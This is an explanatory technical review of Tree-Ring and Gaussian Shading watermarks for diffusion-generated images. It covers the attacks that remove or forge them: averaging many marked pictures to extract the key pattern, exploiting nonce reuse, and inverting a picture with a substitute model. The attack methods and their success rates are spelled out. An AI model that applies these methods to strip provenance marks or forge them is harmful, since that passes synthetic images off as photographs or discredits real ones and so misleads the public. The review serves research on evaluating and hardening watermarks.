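# Removal, averaging and steganalysis attacks on Tree-Ring and other semantic diffusion watermarks

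## How Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading mark the starting noise

A watermark for AI-generated images is a hidden signal that lets the operator of an image generator recognise its pictures later. Platforms and news organisations could use it to label synthetic images, and an operator could use it to find out which customer made one. Most older methods add a faint overlay to the finished picture. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) and *Gaussian Shading* (Z. Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced two newer methods, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading. Both instead shape the random noise from which the generator starts, so the mark appears as differences in the picture's content and layout. Researchers call such marks semantic watermarks.

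An attacker might make the mark unreadable (removal) to pass off a generated picture as a photograph, or plant a mark in a real picture (forgery) to discredit it. How hard either attack is depends on where the mark sits and how the detector reads it.

### From noise to picture and back

A diffusion model generates an image from an array of random numbers, the starting noise, by removing noise in many small steps. At each step a neural network predicts the noise still present. Most current models do this in a compressed space instead of on pixels because, as *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) explains, diffusion models tend to use much of their capacity on imperceptible details. An autoencoder (VAE), a network that converts images to a smaller "latent" array and back, handles those details separately. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open model common in watermark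 research, a 512 by 512 pixel image has a latent of four channels, each with 64 by 64 numbers.

Early samplers injected fresh randomness at every step, which makes the path from noise to picture hard to retrace. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, took the randomness out, and their deterministic sampler is known as DDIM. Let $x_t$ be the array at step $t$, and let $\bar\alpha_t$ be a number that falls from 1 for the clean picture towards 0 for pure noise. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, write the predicted noise as $\epsilon(x_t,t,C)$, where $C$ is the user's text prompt. The sampler estimates the finished latent and then mixes a little less noise back in:

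$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon(x_t,t,C)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon(x_t,t,C)$$

The same starting noise and prompt therefore always give the same picture. Song and colleagues also showed that the step amounts to Euler's method for solving a differential equation: follow the current slope for a short distance, then look again. One can follow such an equation in either direction. DDIM inversion starts from the picture and walks towards the noise:

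$$x_{t+1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\hat{x}_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\epsilon(x_t,t,\varnothing)$$

Here $\hat{x}_0$ comes from the same formula as before, and $\varnothing$ stands for an empty prompt, because the detector usually has the picture but not the text that produced it. An exact reversal would need the noise prediction at $x_{t+1}$, but $x_{t+1}$ is what the detector has to compute, so it uses the prediction at $x_t$ instead. This works if neighbouring steps give nearly the same prediction, and *Inversion-DPO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion models, notes that they do when there are many steps.

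The recovered noise is only an estimate, and Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) point out in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* that this would be true even if the detector knew the prompt. Not knowing the prompt adds more error, since generators amplify the prompt's influence by a factor (the guidance scale, typically 7.5 for Stable Diffusion) that the detector cannot undo. The autoencoder also loses some detail. However, neither watermark needs exact values. Wen and colleagues could still detect Tree-Ring reliably at a guidance scale of 18, and it mattered little whether the detector used the same number of steps as the generator.

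### Tree-Ring

Tree-Ring hides its mark in the Fourier transform of the starting noise. This transform rewrites an array as a sum of waves, each with a complex number, called a coefficient, that gives its strength and position. Low frequencies are the broad waves. The operator draws ordinary Gaussian noise, transforms it, and overwrites the coefficients inside a circle around the lowest frequencies with a secret pattern called the key. The operator then reverses the transform and generates the image as usual. In the main experiments, the circle had a radius of 10 and covered roughly 300 of the 4,096 coefficients in one channel.

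Wen and colleagues tried three kinds of key:

- **Zeros.** Every coefficient in the circle becomes 0. Many edits multiply or move coefficients, and neither changes a zero, so this key is very stable. It is also the furthest from Gaussian noise, and there is only one such key.
- **Random.** The operator draws the coefficients from a Gaussian once and keeps them. This disturbs the noise least and allows many keys, but a rotated picture no longer matches.
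- **Rings.** Each concentric ring carries a single value, which the operator draws from a Gaussian. This is the compromise that gave the method its name.

To check an image, the detector inverts it to recover the starting noise, takes the noise's Fourier transform, and averages the absolute differences between the key and the coefficients inside the circle (the L1 distance). It reports a watermark if this distance is below a threshold.

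For a verdict with a known error rate, Wen and colleagues added a statistical test. It assumes that an unmarked picture inverts to Gaussian noise with some unknown variance $\sigma^2$, which the detector estimates from the coefficients $y_i$ inside the circle. It then computes

$$\eta=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i |k_i-y_i|^2$$

where $k_i$ are the values of the key. Summing squared Gaussian values gives the familiar chi-squared distribution. Because the detector first subtracts a fixed key, the values no longer centre on zero and the distribution becomes a *noncentral* chi-squared, with an offset of $\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i|k_i|^2$. The p-value is the probability that an unmarked picture would give an $\eta$ at least this small. The test fails for the zeros key: there the estimated variance of a marked picture is itself close to zero, which makes the p-value far too large.

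The argument for using rings relies on standard properties of the Fourier transform. Rotating an array rotates its transform by the same angle, so a ring with a single value all the way round is unchanged. Cropping a picture and scaling it back up stretches the content, which squeezes the transform towards its centre, so broad rings still partly overlap with their old positions. Rings protect less well against sideways shifts, which change the phase of each coefficient by a different amount. These properties hold for the noise array, but people rotate and crop the picture that the model makes from it. Wen and colleagues observed that the invariance carries over to the picture and called this curious, but they did not derive it.

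The key embedded in Tree-Ring's starting noise differs slightly from the one the method describes. Pei Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, centre the pattern differently, following a correction from a successor method called RingID. Lee and Cho (2025), in *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented*, found that part of the key is also lost. The starting noise consists of real numbers, and the Fourier transform of a real array must have a particular symmetry. Tree-Ring's key lacks that symmetry, so transforming it back produces imaginary parts, which the software discards. This removes almost all of the key's imaginary half and part of its real half.

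### Gaussian Shading

Tree-Ring's key can only mark an image as the operator's. It also makes the starting noise slightly non-Gaussian, which an attacker may learn to recognise. Gaussian Shading carries a 256-bit message and leaves no such trace if the operator handles the keys properly.

The operator copies the message until there is one bit for every number in the latent. The stream cipher ChaCha20 then scrambles the copies. It uses a secret key and a nonce (a number meant for a single use) to produce a random-looking string of bits, the keystream, and flips each message bit wherever the keystream has a 1. Each scrambled bit sets the sign of one value in the starting noise, positive for a 1 and negative for a 0. The size of each value is random, as in ordinary Gaussian noise. Since the scrambled bits are half ones and half zeros in no visible order, the complete array follows the same distribution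 as unmarked noise. Without the cipher, the repeated copies would create regular blocks of values with the same sign.

The detector inverts the picture to estimate its starting noise, keeps only the sign of each value and decrypts the resulting bits. It then sets each watermark bit to 1 if more than half of its copies are 1, and to 0 otherwise.

With Gaussian Shading's default settings, a 4 × 64 × 64 latent holds 16,384 values, which carry 64 copies of each of 256 bits. Suppose inversion is poor and recovers each sign correctly only 60% of the time, with independent errors. Each wrong sign corrupts exactly one copy, so an average of 38.4 of a bit's 64 copies are correct, with a standard deviation of about 3.9. The majority vote fails only if the number of correct copies falls to around 32 or lower, so it recovers the bit about 95% of the time (slightly more often for zeros, because ties are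 decoded as 0).

Actual inversion is more accurate than that, but voting corrects its errors less well than it would correct independent ones. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *OSI*, measured Gaussian Shading without any repetition and got 86% of signs right on clean pictures and 66% on average under nine distortions. If the errors were independent, a vote among 64 copies at 66% should recover more than 99% of message bits, but they measured 97%. Presumably damage affects neighbouring values together, and some pictures fared much worse than the average. Z. Yang and colleagues ran a test closer to the idealised case. They inverted marked pictures with the operator's own model, flipped a random share of the latent values and regenerated the images. The message stayed reliably readable while the share was below 40%. At high rates the picture changed so much that they considered it a different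 one.

An operator can use the 256 bits for detection or tracing. For detection, every picture carries the same message, and the detector counts how many bits match. An unmarked picture matches about 128 by chance, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of any higher count. To flag only one unmarked picture in a million, the threshold must be about 166. For tracing, each user gets a separate message, and the detector finds the best match. Each additional user adds another chance of a false match, so the error rate grows roughly in proportion to the number of users. With a million users, keeping the overall rate at one in a million requires about 183 matching bits. Z. Yang and colleagues simulated a service of that size and traced pictures almost perfectly under seven of nine distortions. Accuracy was 95.5% under strong brightening, one of the harder distortions.

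### Measures of detection and picture quality

Every detector has a threshold, and changing it to miss fewer marks causes more false alarms. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of marked images the detector catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unmarked images it wrongly flags. "TPR at 1% FPR" is the TPR when the threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked images. The AUC, or area under the curve, covers all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random marked image scores as more marked than a random unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5. For watermarks that carry a message, bit accuracy is the share of bits the detector reads correctly, and guessing again gives 0.5.

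Other metrics measure image quality. PSNR, in decibels, compares two versions of an image pixel by pixel, and higher means closer. Acceptable values need not be very high. *SDXL* (2023) reports that passing an image through Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder alone gives a PSNR of about 24.5 decibels against the original. LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to two images, which matches human judgement better than comparing pixels does, and lower means more alike. FID measures how much the overall statistics of one set of images differ from those of another, usually real photographs. Lower is better, but the value depends heavily on the number of images and the reference set, so comparisons across studies mean little. The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt.

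PSNR and LPIPS suit measuring the damage an attack does, because the image can be compared before and after the attack. A semantic watermark has no unmarked original to compare with, so FID and the CLIP score are used to measure any degradation it causes. For the Rings variant of Tree-Ring, FID rose from 25.29 to 25.93 and the CLIP score hardly changed.

### The first robustness tests

Wen and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2 with 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked images per run. They applied 75-degree rotation, strong JPEG compression, random cropping with rescaling, blur, added noise and brightness changes. The table gives the AUC for each, followed by the averages over the clean images and all six distortions.

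| Key | Clean | Rotation | JPEG | Crop | Blur | Noise | Brightness | Average AUC | Average TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.877 | 0.907 | 0.963 | 0.715 |
| Random | 1.000 | 0.486 | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.994 | 0.918 | 0.702 |
| Rings | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 0.983 | 0.975 | 0.694 |

The rings did what their designers hoped under rotation, where the random key fell to guessing. Under cropping they brought no advantage over it.

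Tree-Ring's average AUC was 0.975, but its average TPR at a 1% false alarm rate was 0.694, so about three in ten marked images escaped detection. The detector caught every undistorted marked image, which means it missed more than a third of those altered by the six distortions. The AUC is higher because it averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Only a hundredth of that range lies below 1%, the only part that a platform with millions of genuine photographs could tolerate. A detector with a TPR of 0.694 at a 1% false alarm rate could still reach an AUC of 0.997. The two measures also rank the three keys differently, with the rings key best by AUC and worst by TPR. Tree-Ring was well ahead of its predecessors by both measures. RivaGAN, the strongest of them, had an AUC of 0.854 and a TPR of 0.448.

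Later tests broadly agree with the less favourable number. Lee and Cho measured Tree-Ring's TPR at 1% FPR as 0.957 on clean images and 0.655 when averaged across clean images and eleven distortions. Some of the distortions were regeneration attacks, which rebuild the picture with a generative model and which semantic marks supposedly resist better than overlays do. A version of Tree-Ring that restores the missing symmetry and confines the pattern to the centre of the latent averaged 0.971.

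Z. Yang and colleagues compared the two schemes at a much stricter false positive rate of one in a million. Across nine distortions, Gaussian Shading detected at least 99.6% of marked images, and Tree-Ring with the random key detected about 90% on average. Tree-Ring failed almost completely under added noise and strong brightening but was almost perfect under the other seven distortions. The tests did not include rotation, which would have lowered detection with the random key.

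None of these distortions is designed to remove the watermark. Wen and colleagues defined their adversary as someone who applies common image manipulations, and they considered the watermark protected in part because outsiders don't have the model needed for inversion.

### What "performance-lossless" assumes

Z. Yang and colleagues call Gaussian Shading "performance-lossless" and offer a proof that no efficient test can tell a marked image from an unmarked one without the key. If such a test existed, one could use any string of bits to sample the noise, then denoise it, decode the picture and apply the test. Each step is efficient, so this would be an efficient way to distinguish the output of ChaCha20 from truly random bits, which nobody knows how to do.

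The argument is sound for one image, but Thietke, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Towards A Correct Usage of Cryptography in Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, observed that it does not cover the normal case, in which a user makes many images. If the operator reuses the same key and nonce, the keystream repeats, and all of that user's images start from noise with the same pattern of signs. An attacker can invert two of the images and see that the signs largely agree. Thietke and colleagues proved a stronger result for attackers who have already seen many marked images, provided the operator never reuses a nonce.

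Reusing a nonce also reduces image quality. In their measurements, FID was 66.7 both without a watermark and with a fresh nonce for every image, but 69.0 with a repeated nonce. The average LPIPS distance between generated images, a measure of their variety, fell from 0.63 to 0.55. The original quality figures do not reflect this because the published code draws a new key for every image, as Gunn and colleagues noticed.

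If every image gets a fresh nonce, however, the operator has to store them all, and the detector has to try every one to check a single picture. Each try adds another chance of a false match. Later schemes put the changing part into the picture itself. Gunn and colleagues choose the signs with an error-correcting code whose output looks random and differs each time, and *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) uses such a code to embed a 32-bit seed. Operators of the original scheme can reduce the number of nonces by reusing a small pool or keeping one for a whole session. According to *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026), practical deployments frequently do this, and an attacker who collects enough of their images can then tell marked from unmarked ones.

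## Extracting the key by averaging many images, 2024

Tree-Ring puts the same key into every picture, but the content varies. Averaging many marked pictures should therefore blur the content and leave what the pictures share. In *Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?*, Pei Yang, Ci and colleagues used this to remove Tree-Ring marks without the provider's model, detector or key. The work first appeared in June 2024 as *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, with ten image watermarks instead of the later version's twelve. Steganalysis is the statistical analysis of files to reveal a hidden signal.

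### How averaging isolates the pattern

The attack treats the watermark as a fixed overlay. It assumes that a marked picture $x_w$ is an unmarked picture $x_\varnothing$ plus a pattern $\delta_w$ that does not depend on the content:

$$x_w = x_\varnothing + \delta_w$$

The attacker averages $n$ marked pictures to get $\bar{x}_w$, averages $n$ unmarked ones to get $\bar{x}_\varnothing$, and takes the difference:

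$$\hat\delta_w=\bar{x}_w-\bar{x}_\varnothing$$

Subtracting this estimate from a marked picture should remove the mark, and adding it to a clean picture should forge one.

Pei Yang and colleagues tested two versions of the averaging attack. In the paired version, each marked picture has an unmarked counterpart, which is the original photograph for an overlay method or a picture made from the same prompt for Tree-Ring. An outsider rarely has these counterparts, so the unpaired version uses any unmarked pictures. The team took theirs from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

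The unpaired version needs many pictures because averaging removes their content only gradually. Suppose a pixel's brightness varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 50 grey levels (out of 255), and the pattern has an amplitude of 2. If the mark really is an overlay, subtracting the clean version of a picture from its watermarked twin cancels the content exactly, so one pair is enough. With unrelated pictures, each average of $n$ pictures varies by $50/\sqrt{n}$, so the difference between the two averages contains leftover content of about $50\sqrt{2/n}$. This leftover is as strong as the pattern at $n=1{,}250$ and half as strong at $n=5{,}000$.

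However, the estimate contains the whole pattern at any $n$. Averaging more images only reduces the leftover image content that the attacker subtracts along with the pattern. In a removal attack, increasing $n$ therefore does more to limit damage to the image than to weaken the watermark.

In another variant, Pei Yang and colleagues inverted the marked pictures to their starting noise with DDIM, as Tree-Ring's own detector does, and averaged the results. This needs a suitable diffusion model but no clean pictures, because ordinary noise averages to zero. Averaging over $n$ pictures preserves the Fourier coefficients inside Tree-Ring's circle, while the others shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. As the number of pictures grew, the Fourier transform of the average showed rings almost identical to the true key.

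### Results on twelve watermarks

Pei Yang and colleagues estimated patterns from sets of 5 to 5,000 pictures and subtracted them from 100 marked test pictures. The table gives the detector's performance before and after the subtraction. For RingID, performance is the share of pictures whose key the detector identified correctly.

| Watermark | Measure | Before | 5 unpaired | 5,000 unpaired | 5,000 paired |
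|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | AUC | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.241 | 0.259 |
| RingID | Keys identified | 1.000 | 0.180 | 0.130 | 0.140 |
| Gaussian Shading | Bit accuracy | 0.999 | 0.490 | 0.462 | 0.462 |
| RAWatermark | AUC | 0.714 | 0.133 | 0.574 | 0.502 |
| DwtDctSvd | Bit accuracy | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.572 | 0.317 |
| RoSteALS | Bit accuracy | 0.994 | 0.402 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| Stable Signature | Bit accuracy | 0.998 | 0.929 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
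| WmAdapter | Bit accuracy | 0.902 | 0.825 | 0.903 | 0.903 |
| RivaGAN | Bit accuracy | 0.973 | 0.738 | 0.967 | 0.973 |
| SSL | Bit accuracy | 0.928 | 0.531 | 0.917 | 0.929 |
| HiDDeN | Bit accuracy | 0.976 | 0.804 | 0.961 | 0.960 |
| DwtDct | Bit accuracy | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

The attack worked on the first six watermarks, which Pei Yang and colleagues call content-agnostic because they add much the same pattern to every picture. Once the average included enough pictures, the attack barely affected the other six, most of which adapt the mark to the picture.

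Tree-Ring's AUC of 0.24 is worse than guessing, because a random attacked picture scored as more marked than a random unmarked one only 24% of the time. The subtraction apparently overshoots, leaving the recovered noise further from the key than an unmarked picture's noise. A detector could treat unusually large distances as suspicious, but reversing the test in this way would give an AUC of only 0.76.

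With its threshold set for 1% false alarms, the detector caught every watermarked picture before the attack. After the attack, it still caught 8% at $n=5$ and 14% at $n=5{,}000$. Perfect removal would lower the rate to about 1%, so the mark survived in a minority of pictures. The test used only 100 pictures, so the true rate at $n=5{,}000$ could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%.

The averaging attack works well with only five images, partly because the estimate contains the whole pattern at any $n$ and partly because leftover image content distorts the pictures. Subtracting the average of five unrelated images cut SSL's bit accuracy almost to guessing, but accuracy was 0.917 with 5,000 images and 0.895 with five pairs, which leave little content behind. The attack had therefore distorted the pictures without finding SSL's mark. Tree-Ring's AUC stayed low at $n=5{,}000$, where little leftover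 content remains, so distortion cannot be the main reason there. Pei Yang and colleagues also applied blur, noise and an eightfold increase in brightness, and none of these defeated the detector.

They saw almost no artefacts when averaging more than 50 pairs or more than about 100 unpaired pictures, except with Gaussian Shading. Their PSNR figures cannot confirm this, because PSNR was measured between each picture and its unmarked version. A Tree-Ring picture differs so much from its unmarked version that the PSNR was already 15.6 decibels before the attack, and it was 15.5 after.

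In their table of Tree-Ring detection rates, the forgery row lists 1.00 for untouched clean pictures and 0.00 for forgeries at every $n$. These values make sense as the share of pictures that the detector correctly rejected, which was all of the clean ones and none of the forgeries. If they were the share accepted as marked, forgery would always have failed, but the text reports the opposite, and the histograms show forged pictures overlapping with genuinely marked ones.

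Later tests support that reading. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) ran the averaging attack with 5,000 marked pictures as a baseline for their own attacks. They used four generators: a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 they had trained on anime, SDXL, PixArt-Σ and FLUX.1. The table shows the share of pictures their detectors accepted as marked, at a false positive rate of 1% for Tree-Ring and one in a million for Gaussian Shading. PSNR and LPIPS compare each Tree-Ring picture before and after removal.

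| Generator | Tree-Ring, after removal | Tree-Ring, forged | PSNR | LPIPS | Gaussian Shading, after removal | Gaussian Shading, forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD2.1-Anime | 0.00 | 1.00 | 28.9 | 0.014 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SDXL | 0.01 | 1.00 | 22.4 | 0.046 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.19 | 0.93 | 16.3 | 0.075 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 26.5 | 0.013 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

This is a solid replication for Tree-Ring on models that differ a good deal from one another. The low PSNR for PixArt-Σ points to a limit of the method. When Müller and colleagues forged marks with that model, PSNR was 16.3 decibels with 50 pictures and 16.7 with 5,000. The worked example assumed that marked and clean pictures have the same average apart from the mark. If a generator's pictures are darker than the clean ones, for example, averaging more of them doesn't remove that difference. This is probably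 what happened here, and an even shift in brightness or colour would also explain why LPIPS stayed low.

### The conflict over Gaussian Shading

The two groups got opposite results on Gaussian Shading. Pei Yang and colleagues reduced its bit accuracy to 0.56 according to their main text, or 0.46 in their appendix. Both values are close to guessing, but the attack visibly damaged the images. Müller and colleagues found that averaging neither removed nor forged the watermark on any of the four generators.

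Müller and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how keys were handled. They drew a new key and nonce for every image, as the published Gaussian Shading code does, and they write that Pei Yang and colleagues used the same key and nonce throughout. The paper by Pei Yang and colleagues does not confirm or contradict this, because its implementation notes cover Tree-Ring and RingID but not how they handled Gaussian Shading's keys.

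The results of Pei Yang and colleagues do, however, fit the explanation that they reused Gaussian Shading's key. With a fresh keystream, each value in the starting noise is positive in half of the pictures and negative in the other half, so the average contains no common pattern, and subtracting it could not have reduced bit accuracy to chance. With a repeated keystream and message, the signs never change, so each value averages about +0.8 or −0.8 instead of 0, and this shared part makes up 64% of the noise's variance. Tree-Ring, by comparison, fixes less than 2% of the latent's coefficients. Key reuse would also explain why the researchers found Gaussian Shading's extracted pattern unusually strong and why subtracting it changed the picture's content.

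Gaussian Shading's designers write in *Gaussian Shading++* that the original scheme needs a unique key for each image. Key reuse therefore explains the conflict well, although Pei Yang and colleagues don't say so directly.

The averaging result still matters for operators who reuse the same key and nonce. Thietke and colleagues point out that this is the efficient configuration to deploy, and Gunn and colleagues assumed it when they compared their own scheme with Gaussian Shading. *Hidden in the Noise* (Arabi, Feuer and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes Gaussian Shading as using a key for each user. Under that arrangement, a customer who wants to remove the mark can average pictures from their own account. If a Tree-Ring operator uses one key for the whole service, pictures from any account will work.

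### Is Tree-Ring semantic at all?

The extracted patterns led Pei Yang and colleagues to ask whether watermarks in the starting noise are semantic at all or merely carry a fixed low-level pattern into the picture. Averages of Tree-Ring pictures show ripples that spread from the corners and overlap in the middle. Averages of the inverted noise show nearly the same ripples, which are what the key's rings look like after an inverse Fourier transform. The key apparently passes through the generator and leaves a faint copy of itself in the pixels.

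Forgery provides the best evidence for the fixed pattern. Müller and colleagues added the extracted ripple to real photographs, whose content and layout Tree-Ring had not influenced, and the detectors accepted at least 90% of them. Detection therefore doesn't require a semantic change in the picture. The ripple is also not especially faint. On SD2.1-Anime, the forged photographs had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 29.3 decibels with Tree-Ring and 32.8 with Gaussian Shading, which had no common pattern to extract. A lower ratio means a larger change. If the leftover content was equally strong in both cases, the ripple has a typical strength of about 6.5 grey levels, roughly three times the amplitude in the example above. It would then be as strong as the leftover content when around 120 pictures are averaged. That agrees with Pei Yang and colleagues' impression that about 100 unpaired pictures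 are enough to avoid most visible artefacts.

Tree-Ring clearly changes the content of pictures. The PSNR between marked pictures and their twins is 15.6 decibels, far too low for a faint overlay, and subtracting the ripple did not bring the pictures any closer to those twins. Averaging can only find what the key does to every picture alike. Effects that depend on the prompt or on the rest of the noise average out, whether or not they help detection. The term "semantic watermark" therefore fairly describes how Tree-Ring changes pictures, but is misleading about what its detector relies on. The same experiments do not support this criticism of Gaussian Shading with fresh keys, since no common ripple appears in its pictures.

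### Remedies

Pei Yang and colleagues suggest that operators of existing schemes use several keys. If an attacker's collection mixes three independent keys equally, each pattern shrinks to a third of its strength in the average. Subtracting that average from a picture leaves two thirds of the picture's own pattern and adds negatives of the other two at one-third strength. Collecting more pictures does not change these proportions. In the worked example, each pattern in the average would fall to 0.67 grey levels, and the leftover image content would shrink to that level only at $n=11{,}250$.

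In their test, mixing three Tree-Ring keys raised the AUC after the attack from below 0.2 to above 0.7, a large improvement that still leaves a poor detector. They call mixing keys a mitigation, not a solution, and a similar test with DwtDctSvd, an older overlay method, supports their caution. Mixing keys helped against the paired attack, but in the unpaired version accuracy fell below 0.1 once the collection contained more than four watermarks, which they could not explain.

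Using many more keys would dilute each pattern further, but Tree-Ring's detector confuses keys more often as their number grows. Arabi and colleagues found that it identified the right key in 79% of undistorted pictures with 32 keys, but in only 20% with 2,048. RingID addresses this by placing different kinds of pattern in different channels of the starting noise, as the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes. With 2,048 keys, RingID identified the right one in every undistorted picture, and in 82% of pictures on average when Arabi and colleagues included distortions. This makes rotating keys more practical, but RingID offers little protection if the operator keeps using the same key. In Pei Yang and colleagues' test, the averaging attack left only 13% of RingID's keys identifiable.

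Pei Yang and colleagues recommend that new watermarks depend on the picture's content. HiDDeN, for example, feeds the image into the network that creates the mark, and the pattern they extracted from it in the paired version of the attack faded to nothing as they averaged more pictures. However, such schemes typically add a faint signal to the finished picture, which regeneration with a generative model can remove, so an operator who replaced Tree-Ring with one of them would exchange a weakness to averaging for a weakness to regeneration. To resist averaging, a mark only has to differ from picture to picture, and randomness can also achieve this.

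WIND, a scheme by Arabi and colleagues, picks each image's starting noise at random from a large pool, which held 100,000 noises in the main tests. The operator can regenerate each noise from its number and a secret. The whole noise array serves as the mark. To check a picture, the detector inverts it to recover the noise, then looks for the most similar noise in the pool. On a scale where 1 is identical, the recovered noise had an average similarity of 0.89 to the right entry and 0.00 to unrelated noise. To avoid searching the whole pool, WIND also adds a RingID pattern that identifies a smaller group of noises.

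When Arabi and colleagues tried the averaging attack on WIND, they could remove or forge the group pattern but not the full mark. If the group pattern is gone, the detector can still search the entire pool of noises, which takes longer. An operator who searches only the indicated group would miss the mark. The protection also depends on the size of the pool. A service that made 500 million pictures from 100,000 noises would use each noise about 5,000 times, as many pictures as Müller and colleagues averaged, though an attacker would still have to work out which pictures share a noise. Arabi and colleagues acknowledge that a small pool combined with a very large number of pictures could make the attack possible again.

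The pseudorandom codes in Gunn and colleagues' scheme and Gaussian Shading++ avoid the pool. *FARI* (2026), a paper on faster inversion, describes these schemes as the main answers to Gaussian Shading's key reuse problem. Their designers argue, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test can tell many marked starting noises from ordinary ones. This argument covers the averaging attack because comparing two averages is an efficient test. Thietke and colleagues' proof covers it for the original Gaussian Shading with fresh nonces. The codes also have drawbacks. Gaussian Shading++ uses half of the latent for the seed, leaving only half for the message. According to its designers, Gunn and colleagues' scheme is robust only if the detector uses the same guidance scale as the generator, a setting that users can often change and the detector does not know.

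## Removal with a substitute model, 2024 to 2026

Averaging fails when every picture has its own key. Other attacks use a substitute model in place of the provider's generator or detector, and some of them need only one watermarked picture, the one they alter.

The earliest substitute-model attacks, from 2023 and early 2024, are now mainly of historical interest because they relied on strong assumptions. Lukas, Diaa and colleagues (2023) optimised pictures against Tree-Ring keys they had generated themselves, using a weaker model with the same architecture as the provider's. An, Ding and colleagues (2024), in the benchmark *WAVES*, trained a classifier to imitate the detector. One version was trained on marked and unmarked pictures made with the provider's own model. Lin and Juarez (2025) point out in *A Crack in the Bark* that an attacker who had that model could simply generate unmarked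 pictures. When An and colleagues used public photographs as the unmarked examples instead, the Tree-Ring detector still detected 99% of the attacked pictures.

### Inverting one picture with an unrelated model

Inverting a marked picture does not require the provider's own model: Müller and colleagues showed that an unrelated one is often good enough. Their attacker always uses Stable Diffusion 2.1, whatever the provider runs. The attacker encodes the marked picture into a latent $z_0$ and inverts it with DDIM to get an estimate $\tilde z_T$ of the starting noise. The attacker then looks for a change $\delta$ to the latent that minimises

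$$\big\lVert\, \mathcal{I}(z_0+\delta)+\tilde z_T \,\big\rVert_2$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is inversion with the substitute model. This is zero when the altered latent inverts to $-\tilde z_T$, the exact negative of the original estimate. Gradient descent moves the latent in that direction step by step, and the decoder turns the result back into a picture.

The negative is a good target because Gaussian Shading stores its message in signs, so flipping a sign flips one copy of a message bit. If most signs flip, the majority vote returns the opposite of the message. Duong, Lei and Lau (2026) repeated the attack in *PGID* and measured a bit accuracy of 0.26 after 50 steps, 0.03 after 100 and 0.01 after 150, whereas random damage would have left it near 0.5.

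For Tree-Ring, negating the noise negates its Fourier coefficients, which puts each one twice as far from the key as zero is. The zeros key should be an exception because negating it leaves it unchanged.

A provider could exploit this overshoot by also searching for the message with every bit flipped, because 2 matching bits out of 256 are as unlikely by chance as 254. The check would fail on pictures where the attack flipped only about half of the bits.

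Müller and colleagues tested whether one model's inversion works against another's watermark. They estimated the noise with one model, generated a new picture from it, and ran the provider's detector on the result. Bit accuracy was close to 100% among Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a community-trained relative. It was also high for two models with the same architecture trained from scratch on other data. Success correlated with how similarly the two models' autoencoders behaved. This makes sense because inversion starts from the autoencoder's latent. If two autoencoders represent a picture in much the same way, both noise predictors start from nearly the same latent, and both have learned the same task. The estimate can also be fairly rough, since Gaussian Shading's vote tolerates many wrong signs.

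The table shows the share of pictures the provider still detected after removal, at a false positive rate of one in a million for Gaussian Shading and 1% for Tree-Ring. Each figure comes from 100 pictures. PSNR and LPIPS are for the Tree-Ring pictures.

| Provider's model | Gaussian Shading, 50 steps | Gaussian Shading, 150 steps | Tree-Ring, 50 steps | Tree-Ring, 150 steps | PSNR, 50 steps | PSNR, 150 steps | LPIPS, 150 steps |
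|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD2.1-Anime | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 0.182 |
| SDXL | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 24.3 | 21.5 | 0.219 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 23.9 | 20.8 | 0.248 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 23.7 | 21.5 | 0.275 |

Müller and colleagues compared removal attacks, and only their own worked on Gaussian Shading with fresh keys. Gunn and colleagues had succeeded with a substitute detector, but only because they reused the key and nonce.

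Removal slightly reduces image quality. After 150 steps, PSNR was between 19 and 22 decibels for both watermarks, a few decibels lower than after a pass through the autoencoder alone. Müller and colleagues attribute the low PSNR to small shifts in edges, which change many pixels by a large amount. Small faces and lettering are visibly degraded, although an attacker can exclude those areas from the changes. Stopping after 100 steps changes the image less but removes Tree-Ring less reliably. The detector still found the watermark in 33% of the SDXL images and 41% of the PixArt-Σ images.

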